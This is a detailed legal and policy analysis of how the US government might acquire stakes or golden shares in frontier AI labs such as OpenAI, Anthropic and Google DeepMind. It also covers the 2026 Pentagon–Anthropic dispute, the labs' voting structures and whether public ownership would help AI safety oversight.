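| MP Materials | A guaranteed price and a guaranteed customer | Most of their customers are private |

Lawyers have written a lot about the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, but very little about how the government could acquire shares in a lab. Conclusions about foreign investment, federal loans and gifts therefore rest largely on inference from the statutes and earlier deals.

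### A golden share as a condition of foreign investment

CFIUS could demand a golden share in a lab only if a foreign investor made a deal that the committee has power to review. A purchase that gives a foreigner control of an American company qualifies. A smaller investment can also qualify if it meets two conditions. The company must work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor must get a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in how the company handles its technology or data. Frontier labs probably meet the first condition, since they hold personal data on millions of users.

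Several labs have foreign investors. OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars from Japan's SoftBank, and a smaller amount from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and xAI's include Qatar's fund and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so foreigners invest in it by buying Alphabet stock. There appears to be no public evidence that any of these investors has a board seat, a board observer or access to technical information at a lab. CFIUS normally cannot review an investment that comes without such rights.

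Even a reviewable investment might not support a golden share, because CFIUS conditions can address only the risks that the investment creates. If a Gulf fund bought 2% of a lab and received an observer seat, CFIUS could ask the lab to cancel the seat or keep the observer out of technical discussions. A government veto over the release of new models would be much harder to justify, because the fund's investment wouldn't have created the risks of releasing them. Nippon was buying all of U.S. Steel, so the government could trace many more risks to the purchase.

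A lab could also refuse the condition and give up the investor. Nippon would have lost its acquisition by refusing, but a lab that turned away one foreign fund could raise the money from Americans. Refusing would be harder for a lab that relied on one foreign investor to pay for its next data centers.

CFIUS has the clearest legal authority to demand a veto share in a lab, but only if a foreign investor acquires a large stake or unusual rights. The fear of near-nationalization that Cooley and colleagues raised over U.S. Steel is therefore premature for the labs. A stock market listing would make foreign investors less likely to acquire such a stake or rights, because they could buy small blocks of shares on the exchange, and early investors' special rights usually end when a company lists. CFIUS could still review a foreign takeover of a listed lab.

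### Shares in return for grants, loans or land

According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government has often taken stakes in exchange for money that Congress meant to provide without ownership conditions. The labs have little money of this kind for officials to convert into equity. The $8.9 billion that the government converted into Intel stock would have bought only about 1% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation.

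The government could seek a stake in a lab when it offers new federal support. The Lithium Americas deal is a better model for this than Intel's. When the Energy Department took warrants in Lithium Americas, it also deferred $182 million of the company's loan payments, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*. A lab that borrowed from the department to build a data center might agree to a similar deal if construction costs rose. The department has also offered some of its land for AI data centers, and a developer that needs a site with a power supply may accept terms it would reject elsewhere.

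Making warrants a condition of a new loan would avoid one objection to the Intel deal. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argued that once the government has granted money, the recipient may use it as it likes. A lab applying for a new loan would know that the terms included warrants. Federal lenders also have a stronger legal case for taking warrants than grant-making agencies do. An agency leasing land, however, would still need a law that let it accept stock as rent.

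The government might end up with a stake in a lab's supplier instead of the lab itself. Labs rent much of their computing power, so the borrower would often be a data-center developer or an electricity supplier. Warrants in a power company would give the government no claim on the lab that used the power. To get a claim on the lab, the department would have to require it to guarantee the loan or contribute its own warrants.

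The labs haven't shown much interest in such loans. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop for data-center financing, but she soon backed away from the idea, and Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees. Their interest could grow quickly if private lenders became reluctant. For now this route could produce a small stake, probably only in a lab that had run into trouble. A listed lab would need federal loans less because it could sell stock to the public, but its market price would make it easier to agree on the terms of a warrant.

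### Buying shares with defense money

The Pentagon could try to buy shares in a lab, as it did at MP Materials, but its legal authority to buy stakes is already doubtful for miners and missile makers. In September, *'This pushes the boundaries'* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the White House had helped the Pentagon prepare a legal opinion defending stakes in more than half a dozen companies. The opinion doesn't appear to be public. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) cites a person familiar with the process who said Congress had repeatedly declined to let the Office of Strategic Capital buy equity.

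Press mentions another possible basis, the Pentagon's "other transaction" authority, which lets it make certain agreements outside the normal procurement rules. This might suit a lab better than the power to develop mines and factories, since the Pentagon uses these agreements for new technology. But the authority to pay for a prototype doesn't obviously let the Pentagon own the company that makes it.

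Money is an equally large obstacle. The Pentagon's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 includes a $1 billion National Security Investment Fund, according to the Cato Institute. The whole fund would buy about 0.1% of OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service puts the department's total Defense Production Act request for that year at about $30.4 billion. If Congress approved all of it and the Pentagon spent none of it on minerals, chemicals or missiles, the money could buy less than 4% of OpenAI.

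Once a lab is publicly listed, the Pentagon could buy its shares on the market without asking the lab. The Pentagon would still need legal authority, and a 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $50 billion.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has more leverage over labs as a customer than as an investor, and it used that leverage against Anthropic in early 2026. This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare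 and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined that second threat. Title I of the act lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do regularly. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and require companies to accept contracts, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The government could argue that Claude without contractual restrictions is the same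 product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad wording slightly favored the government on removing the restrictions, but saw a much weaker case for forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude.

None of these powers naturally extends to taking stock. An order for AI services would let the Pentagon use a model, but Anthropic's owners would still own the company. The requisition power in Title II of the original act came closest, but Press notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953.

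The rest of the act is less secure. Its main powers lapsed in September 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts. Congress revived them, but they were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. Eight days later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III funding, so the administration evidently thought it could still use at least part of the act. The House bill to renew the act would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies. That might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

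Hegseth never issued a production order. Anthropic refused his terms on February 26, and the next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were cutting off Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders. Yet on March 4, after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close here" on a contract.

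Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused the supply chain statute. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority found the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

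Neither court considered a demand for shares, but their reasoning suggests that the Pentagon would struggle to call a lab a supply chain risk for refusing to sell it stock. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion of military systems by an adversary. Even the appeals court's broader view depended on a fear about how Claude would work, and a refusal to sell stock gives no reason for such a fear. The Pentagon could probably still decline to renew the lab's contract, because it may choose its suppliers.

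An official's threat may work even if it isn't legally sound. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only had to make his threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that OpenAI's structure makes it easier for the company to accept such terms, because it can present the revenue as support for its charitable mission. A lab might give up shares under a similar threat if it cared less about them than Anthropic cared about its restrictions.

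Still, Anthropic held out against a government-wide ban, and by April officials were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos. The Justice Department also conceded in court that military contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. That concession removed much of the threat to Anthropic's commercial business. Procurement pressure could win a stake from a lab that depended on government contracts, but the largest labs can afford to lose them. Refusing would be harder for a publicly listed lab, because a public threat could sink its share price within hours. Agreeing would also be riskier, because any shareholder could sue the directors, as Richard Paisner sued Intel's.

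### A gift of shares

The government needs no bargaining power if a lab wants to give its shares away, but someone in government must have the authority to accept them. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* argues that Congress would at minimum have to create a sovereign wealth fund and name an agency to receive and hold the stock.

The law probably requires less than that for a simple gift. Statutes let the Commerce and Treasury departments accept and hold gifts of property that help with their own work. Commerce could accept OpenAI stock if it could explain how owning it would help the department. A plan to pay dividends to every citizen doesn't fit well with the department's own work, and Commerce would need an appropriation from Congress to send out the payments.

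The Treasury may also accept gifts to reduce the national debt, including property such as shares, but only on condition that it sells them. If OpenAI gave 5% of its stock this way, the Treasury could use the $42.6 billion from the sale to pay off roughly 0.1% of the debt. The public would not share in any later rise in OpenAI's value, though sharing in that rise is the main reason for giving stock instead of cash.

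Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would prefer to put the shares in the Trump Accounts for children. But while the owner is a child, the law limits these accounts to low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies, so they can't hold a block of OpenAI shares. If OpenAI went public and joined a major index, the accounts would own a little of it through those funds, without any gift of shares.

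A lab could, without congressional approval, give its stock to a private trust that makes payments to the public. The trust could hold the shares indefinitely, and its founding documents could set rules for voting them. But the government would not have a stake in the lab.

The lab's directors would also need to defend the gift. Delaware law allows companies to donate to the public welfare, and in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969) a Delaware court upheld a gift of stock worth about $528,000 as reasonable. A $42.6 billion gift from a company that has yet to make a profit would be harder to justify under that standard. Directors could argue that public goodwill protects the business, but the more specific the favor they expected from officials, the less the transfer would look like a gift.

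A privately held lab could reduce this risk by getting its investors to agree in advance. That becomes impractical after the lab goes public, when anyone can buy a share and object. A voluntary gift is the quickest way for a federal agency to acquire some stock, and it would be easier before the lab goes public. A permanent fund that pays citizens would still need an act of Congress.

### A new act of Congress

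Congress could solve most of these problems by authorizing an agency to buy or accept shares in AI companies, deciding who votes the shares, and providing the money. The bills under discussion wouldn't do this. The Senate committee's proposed Pentagon account doesn't cover AI, and the House bill would require an official to report that the company couldn't raise the money privately, which would be hard to say of OpenAI.

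The president couldn't simply order a transfer instead. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorized it.

If Congress forced the labs to hand over stock, the labs would invoke the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay fair compensation, normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. Half of OpenAI would cost the government $426 billion at the March valuation, and the public would gain only if the shares later rose by more than the government's borrowing costs.

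Senator Bernie Sanders's bill labels the transfer of stock to the government a tax, in an attempt to avoid having to compensate the labs. Courts rarely treat even high taxes as takings. The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), about a federal program that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and rejected the argument that growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins. The labs would argue that Sanders's bill similarly takes their stock.

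The government would have two good arguments for distinguishing *Horne*. The raisin program was not a tax, and it took raisins that already existed and belonged to the growers. A company doesn't own its unissued shares in the same way, because they have no value until it issues them. But issuing them free to the Treasury would transfer half the company's value from its existing owners, and a court might give that effect more weight than the legal form. No court appears to have ruled on a federal tax payable only in newly issued stock. *Horne* creates a serious risk that a court would find the compulsory version unconstitutional, particularly at 50%.

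The labs would have little trouble challenging a compulsory transfer of equity in court. After the government rescued AIG and diluted its shareholders, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that claims over the dilution belonged to the insurer, which had chosen not to sue. A lab would have every reason to sue. xAI has already used the Takings Clause to challenge a California law requiring AI companies to disclose information about their training data. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, a judge refused in March to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the disclosures threatened its trade secrets. xAI has appealed.

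Some writers think these limits would matter less in a crisis. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who used to work on the technical side of a frontier lab, assumes that a determined government could rewrite the law or use emergency powers. jhallard focuses more on what would happen afterwards, because a lab is much harder to run by command than a steel foundry. Congress can transfer shares, but the researchers could resign, which would leave the public owning half of a less valuable company.

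A stock market listing would help Congress in one respect, because a court could use the market price to set compensation. But it would also spread ownership to pension funds and millions of savers, who would then have a reason to oppose a compulsory transfer.

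## What rights a stake would confer inside an AI lab

If the government acquired 5% of each leading lab, its rights would vary by lab. At OpenAI, it would have no say in choosing the directors. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, it would have about 4% of the votes or none, depending on the class of shares. The people who set up these companies wanted to prevent outside investors from taking control, and the arrangements they made would also prevent the government from doing so.

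### Who elects the directors

OpenAI's business belongs to OpenAI Group, a for-profit public benefit corporation whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors and can remove them. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the stock and Microsoft held about 27%, but Microsoft couldn't appoint any directors.

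The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on several conditions. The Foundation had to keep its power over the board. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can also halt the release of a model.

Delaware law requires a company's board to approve a merger or a charter change before the shareholders vote on it. The Foundation can therefore stop either one through the directors it appoints, even if every other shareholder supports it.

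Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between a Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors through a special class of stock. The co-founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' share carries a claim on profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, kept these terms.

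The founders' share has existed only since Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes. The founders' share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date.

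Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as choosing four of seven directors and being able to stop company decisions. The trust would have to stop them mainly through the directors it picks, because, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes, the filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

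The trust's position is less secure than its permanent share suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive "Class E" shares, which vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, then unpublished, gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

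Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own, so control of it depends on votes at Alphabet, its parent company. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B stock and together hold just over half the votes, enough to elect the whole board and block a merger or charter change.

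Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, which carry about 14 billion votes. A 5% stake is 600 million shares, which would carry roughly 4% of the votes if they are all Class A. The government couldn't buy the founders' extra votes, because Class B shares normally turn into Class A when their owner sells them.

xAI is part of SpaceX, which gave Elon Musk supervoting shares before it listed in June 2026. He has most of the votes and can choose the directors without anyone else's support. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware rules that govern the other three companies don't apply to it.

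### What 5% of Anthropic would carry

Anyone can now buy Anthropic's Class A stock on Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its initial public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold at $83 each. Investors paid about $93.5 billion in total, but according to the filing, holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Each Class A share has one vote, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the total vote. If the government owned 5% of the Class A shares, it would have 5% of 49.9%, or about 2.5% of the votes on general matters.

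A 5% stake in the company could carry more than 5% of the votes, or none, depending on the class of stock. Anthropic also has "Class N" stock, which has the same claim on profits as Class A but no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock. The table assumes, for illustration, that a quarter of the company's stock is Class N.

| The government's holding | Share of general votes |
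|---|---|
| 5% of the Class A stock | 2.5% |
| 5% of the whole company, all in Class A | 3.3% |
| 5% of the whole company, all in Class N | None |
| 5% of the Class A stock, after the founders' share expires | 5% |

Anthropic has already set aside a nonvoting 5% block of shares for a public purpose. Lichtenberg reports that the company put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. If Anthropic gave the government a similar block, the public would get the same financial return as from Class A stock, but the government would have no ordinary votes.

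The government's voting rights would also depend on who sold it the shares. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so if the government bought Amazon's shares, it would probably get votes that Amazon didn't have. New Class N shares issued directly to the government would carry no votes.

The government couldn't act as a swing voter either. At Harbor Castings, a tenth of the votes could decide the outcome when the private investors disagreed. At Anthropic, the founders have 50.1% of the votes, so they win even if every other shareholder votes against them. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which give the founders more votes until they sell or donate the shares.

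If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If the government held 5% of Class A, it would then in effect have 5% of the total vote, which could tip a close decision. But the trust would still choose most of the directors, and 5% alone wouldn't be enough to elect any of the others.

Delaware law adds a protection by normally giving a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would worsen that class's special rights. If the founders tried to reduce the rights of Class A in particular, the government's 5% of that class would carry 5% of the votes in the separate count, and the founders' special share would carry none.

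### Creating a golden share in a lab

Ordinary stock, even a lot of it, would give the government little control over a lab. A golden share could give it a great deal, but the government can't buy one on the stock market because the lab would first have to create it.

Adding a class of stock with vetoes and a board seat, like the one at U.S. Steel, normally requires the board's approval and then a majority of the outstanding votes. But many listed companies' charters authorize a reserve of preferred stock whose terms the board may set later, so their boards could create a golden share without a shareholder vote.

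A lab could also grant vetoes by contract. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down many of the consent rights that the investment bank Moelis had given its founder in a shareholder agreement. The state legislature responded that year by expressly allowing such agreements. A contract doesn't require amending the charter, but it offers weaker protection because breaking it wouldn't make the lab's decision void.

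At Anthropic, a charter amendment would need the support of a board mostly chosen by the trust, and then of the founders. Public shareholders could not force the change and usually could not prevent it. At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors would have to agree. At Alphabet, the board and the two founders would decide.

Nasdaq's rules could be another obstacle for a listed lab. They restrict new shares that reduce existing shareholders' voting rights, and Nasdaq looks closely at investors who get board seats out of proportion to their investment. A single free share with a board seat and a list of vetoes would invite an objection on those grounds. U.S. Steel didn't have this problem because it has a single owner.

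Google DeepMind seems the closest match to U.S. Steel, since both have a parent company. But a veto in a subsidiary's charter restricts only that subsidiary. Alphabet could avoid it by moving researchers, computing and model development to another part of its business, while Nippon can't easily move U.S. Steel's blast furnaces to another of its companies. An effective golden share would therefore have to be in Alphabet itself, where it could also affect search and advertising.

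### A veto list for an AI lab

The table adapts the U.S. Steel list to an AI lab. No company or official has proposed the adapted version. The middle column shows the approval each decision needs without the golden share. Delaware law lets a charter limit the board's power to run the business, so a charter could include all six vetoes. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers.

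| Decision that would need the government's consent | Approval needed already | Likely effect on safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the lab to a foreign buyer | Board and a majority of votes for a merger | Mostly helpful, but could block a sale to a more careful owner |
| Moving model weights or computing abroad | Usually management alone | Helpful against theft, but could block testing in an allied country |
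| Ending service to the government | Usually management alone | Could block a refusal made for safety reasons |
| Releasing a model's weights | Usually management alone | Helpful if the model is dangerous |
| Changing the public mission | Board and a majority of votes | Prevents a weaker mission, but also a stricter one |
| Pausing development | Usually management alone | Blocks a safety decision directly |

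The veto over a foreign sale would add the least to the government's existing powers, because CFIUS can already review foreign takeovers. The veto would mainly let officials block a sale without having to show a national security risk. It would also need to cover purchases of stock from existing shareholders, which, unlike a merger, don't require the company's approval.

Labs may run their models in foreign data centers to serve customers there, so under a ban on moving model weights abroad, the government would have to decide whether each new foreign data center needed its consent. A narrower clause could cover only unreleased models, or only countries on a list, as the MP Materials contracts do for foreign investors.

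**Ending service.** Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how this veto could obstruct a safety decision. If the company had needed government consent to end its service, officials could have argued that refusing to lift its usage restrictions amounted to ending service. Anthropic could have answered that it was willing to continue on the old terms. The charter would have to define "ending service" carefully to avoid a dispute like the one over idling at Granite City.

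A veto over releasing a model's weights would protect against a mistake that no one can reverse. The rule that makes forbidden acts void could let a court return a steel mill to its owner, but it would be of little use after a lab published weights, because thousands of people might have copies by the time a court ruled. The government would need notice before the release and enough time to ask for an injunction.

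The mission veto would matter most at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose charters state a public purpose. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation can change that purpose through an ordinary charter amendment. At Anthropic, the board and the founders could do so without the support of most public shareholders. If the government held a veto, they would also need its consent, and it could refuse a change that committed the lab to stricter limits on military work.

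The veto over pausing resembles the U.S. Steel clause against idling plants, and it would be the most dangerous term to copy. If safety tests went badly and the directors wanted to stop training a model, they would need government permission, and an official worried about Chinese competitors might refuse. At OpenAI, the veto could also conflict with the Foundation committee's power to halt a release. The attorneys general required that power and would have good reason to object to the veto.

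A golden share lets its holder refuse what the company proposes, but not order a pause. The share could slow development only if the charter required the holder's consent before the lab took a new step, such as starting a training run above a certain size or releasing a more capable model. If these requirements replaced the pause veto, which would let the holder block a pause, the lab could stop whenever it wanted but would need permission to go further.

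### Access to models, test results and security information

A shareholder doesn't get to examine a company's products before they go on sale. A 10% owner of a lab would have no right to test an unreleased model, read the full results of its safety tests or learn how the lab protects its model weights.

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose. Intel shareholder Richard Paisner used this right to get the company's board minutes. Since a 2025 amendment, the right mostly covers formal documents such as the charter, minutes and materials given to the board. If Anthropic's directors received a report on a dangerous test result, the government, as a shareholder, could ask to see it. Getting the underlying data would be much harder, and the process could take months.

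Directors can see far more because they have a right to information reasonably related to their work. A government appointee could ask why a lab released a model despite a poor test result, and could question the staff who made the decision. But directors must generally keep company information confidential, though Delaware courts have sometimes allowed a director to share it with the investor that appointed them. A lab would probably insist on written limits before it let an appointee pass security details to several federal agencies.

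Federal securities rules also normally require a listed company to publish any important private information it gives to a shareholder who might trade on it, unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. If the government learned of a serious flaw in a lab's next model, it would have to avoid selling the lab's stock on the basis of that knowledge.

Large investors usually get the access they need by contract. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models because of a licensing agreement, not because it owns shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents include an investors' rights agreement and separate financing contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of rent for chips. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach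 Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%, which gives Broadcom a way to penalize Anthropic without casting a vote.

The trust's rights offer a more useful precedent for a government that wants information. The charter in force before the listing, loops found, required Anthropic to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. A government share could carry a similar right to advance notice without a veto. Notice would give officials time to use whatever regulatory powers they had.

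The government can also get access without owning anything. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a federal testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major new models before and after their release. Those agreements are voluntary, whereas a legal requirement would bind labs that didn't want to cooperate. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that President Trump had yet to issue an order on AI that could require labs to share new models with government regulators before release. Such a rule would apply to labs whether or not the government owned stock in them.

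### What the directors would owe a government shareholder

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders as a whole. They don't have to follow the wishes of a 5% shareholder, even if that shareholder is the government.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If the government held stock for a public wealth fund, the fund's returns would count among the shareholders' financial interests, with no more weight than any other shareholder's returns.

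Suppose Anthropic could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model three months early, but its safety team wanted that time for more tests. A public wealth fund with 5% of the stock would have a claim on about $500 million of the extra earnings. Anthropic's directors could consider that money and still decide to wait. If OpenAI's directors faced the same choice and it was a question of safety, the conditions set by the attorneys general would bar them from considering the money at all. An official who asked them to hurry for the fund's sake would be asking them to break those conditions.

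Courts give these directors wide discretion. A balancing decision generally meets the legal standard if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice a person of sound judgment could approve. Anthropic's board could probably defend either an early release or a delay.

Owning stock would, however, let the government sue in a way that it can't as a member of the affected public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its stock if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A government with 5% would easily qualify, but so would many private investors. The government could sue the directors for ignoring the public purpose, though a court would be unlikely to tell them how to build a model.

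A director appointed by the government would have the same duties as the rest of the board and couldn't simply vote as the Commerce Department instructed. That director would have somewhat more freedom than David Shapiro has at U.S. Steel, because directors of a public benefit corporation may consider harm to people outside the company, which could include threats to national security. But a director who also worked for the government would have an obvious conflict of interest in a vote on a Pentagon contract and might have to recuse themselves.

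The holder of a golden share has no such duty when it refuses consent, because it isn't a controlling shareholder. The government could therefore block a pause for its own reasons, such as competition with China, even though every director who voted for the pause had to weigh the public's interest before voting.

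## Whether public ownership would help or hinder AI safety oversight

A government with a golden share in an AI lab could block a dangerous release or block a pause, so the share would make AI safer only if the government used it well. Supporters of public stakes argue that the public deserves a return from AI and that officials need the power to stop dangerous decisions. Critics answer that a government that profits from AI will regulate it too gently, and that a veto gives one president too much power over the technology. There appears to be no study yet of how the stakes taken since 2025 have affected regulation, so the best evidence comes from older research on power plants, water utilities and telephone companies.

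### A return for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI companies built their models on work that belongs to everyone and that the public will bear much of the harm if the technology goes wrong. People who contribute to a venture and carry its risks normally share in its gains. Kalash (2026) adds in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that AI companies may also benefit from public computing power, research grants and defense contracts.

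These are good reasons to pay the public, but a tax can do that without making the government an owner. Critics with very different politics make this argument. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public stake and prefers broad taxes and general rules. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier share Bernie Sanders's worry about concentrated wealth but would rather rely on taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centers' energy use.

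Stock can gain value even if a lab has no profit to tax, but it is poorly timed as compensation for risk. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused a disaster, a 5% public stake might fall from $50 billion to a fraction of that within a week, just as the victims needed help. Liability rules and compulsory insurance would provide money after the harm. Kalash notes that the European Union's new product liability law already covers AI software and doesn't require victims to prove fault.

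Neither a tax nor a dividend can stop an unsafe release, so Sanders and Schneier treat public influence over AI as a separate problem. They propose that governments develop their own models, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. They say it is far more transparent than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models but doesn't seriously compete with them on performance. A school could choose Apertus over a commercial product, but that wouldn't prevent a private lab from releasing a dangerous model.

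### A veto over dangerous decisions

A lab's owners receive the profits from a risky release but bear only part of the harm, so they may accept a risk that is bad for everyone else. Some releases are also impossible to undo. If officials would give public safety more weight than the owners do, they should have the power to block a release.

Senator Sanders's bill follows this reasoning. One of the seven members of his proposed commission would represent AI safety expertise, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Some national-security writers also see a role for ownership. A Council on Foreign Relations article by a former assistant defense secretary argues that the government is ultimately responsible for securing the resources a country needs for its defense. The article also asks Congress to define a valid national-security reason for a stake and to outlaw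 conflicts of interest. It is about minerals and chips, but its argument could extend to AI models that the military relies on.

The safety case for public ownership depends on the doubtful assumption that officials would be more cautious than the lab. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and Anthropic refused. An official who worries mainly about Chinese competitors might approve a release that the lab's safety team opposed.

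Regulation could stop the same decisions under published rules that bind every lab. A veto in OpenAI's charter would not cover a dangerous model from Anthropic, Google or a new company. With published rules, labs also know in advance what they may do, and they can ask a court whether an agency followed the rules. A veto is more useful against a danger that regulators did not foresee. At Granite City, U.S. Steel changed its plans within weeks of a warning from Lutnick, whereas federal agencies often take years to write a regulation.

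Supporters of a veto can fairly object that critics are comparing it with a law that doesn't exist. No federal statute appears to require government approval before a lab releases a model. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2 asked, but did not require, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review. In October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. A lab can leave voluntary arrangements like these when a release matters most to it.

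But the government has no veto over any frontier lab either. A lab is unlikely to offer one, and imposing one on every lab would probably require an act of Congress. If Congress can agree to do that, it could pass a licensing law instead.

A government with votes in every lab could also get all of them to slow down together, which no single lab can do. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* treats such coordination as a danger and doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordinating competitors when the government's representatives at every company would have the same goals. For someone who wants a joint pause, that coordination is the plan's main benefit. Congress would do better to authorize joint safety measures openly than to rely on a fund whose rules forbid them.

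### What research shows about golden shares and partial ownership

Evidence on golden shares is thin. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018), a consultancy's review, found little direct research on their economic effects. CFA Institute's *Government Ownership and Corporate Governance* (2013) summarizes a study of EU companies. The study linked state ownership to weaker governance in general, and found that golden shares made governance worse. State involvement looked better in countries with a common-law tradition, such as the United States.

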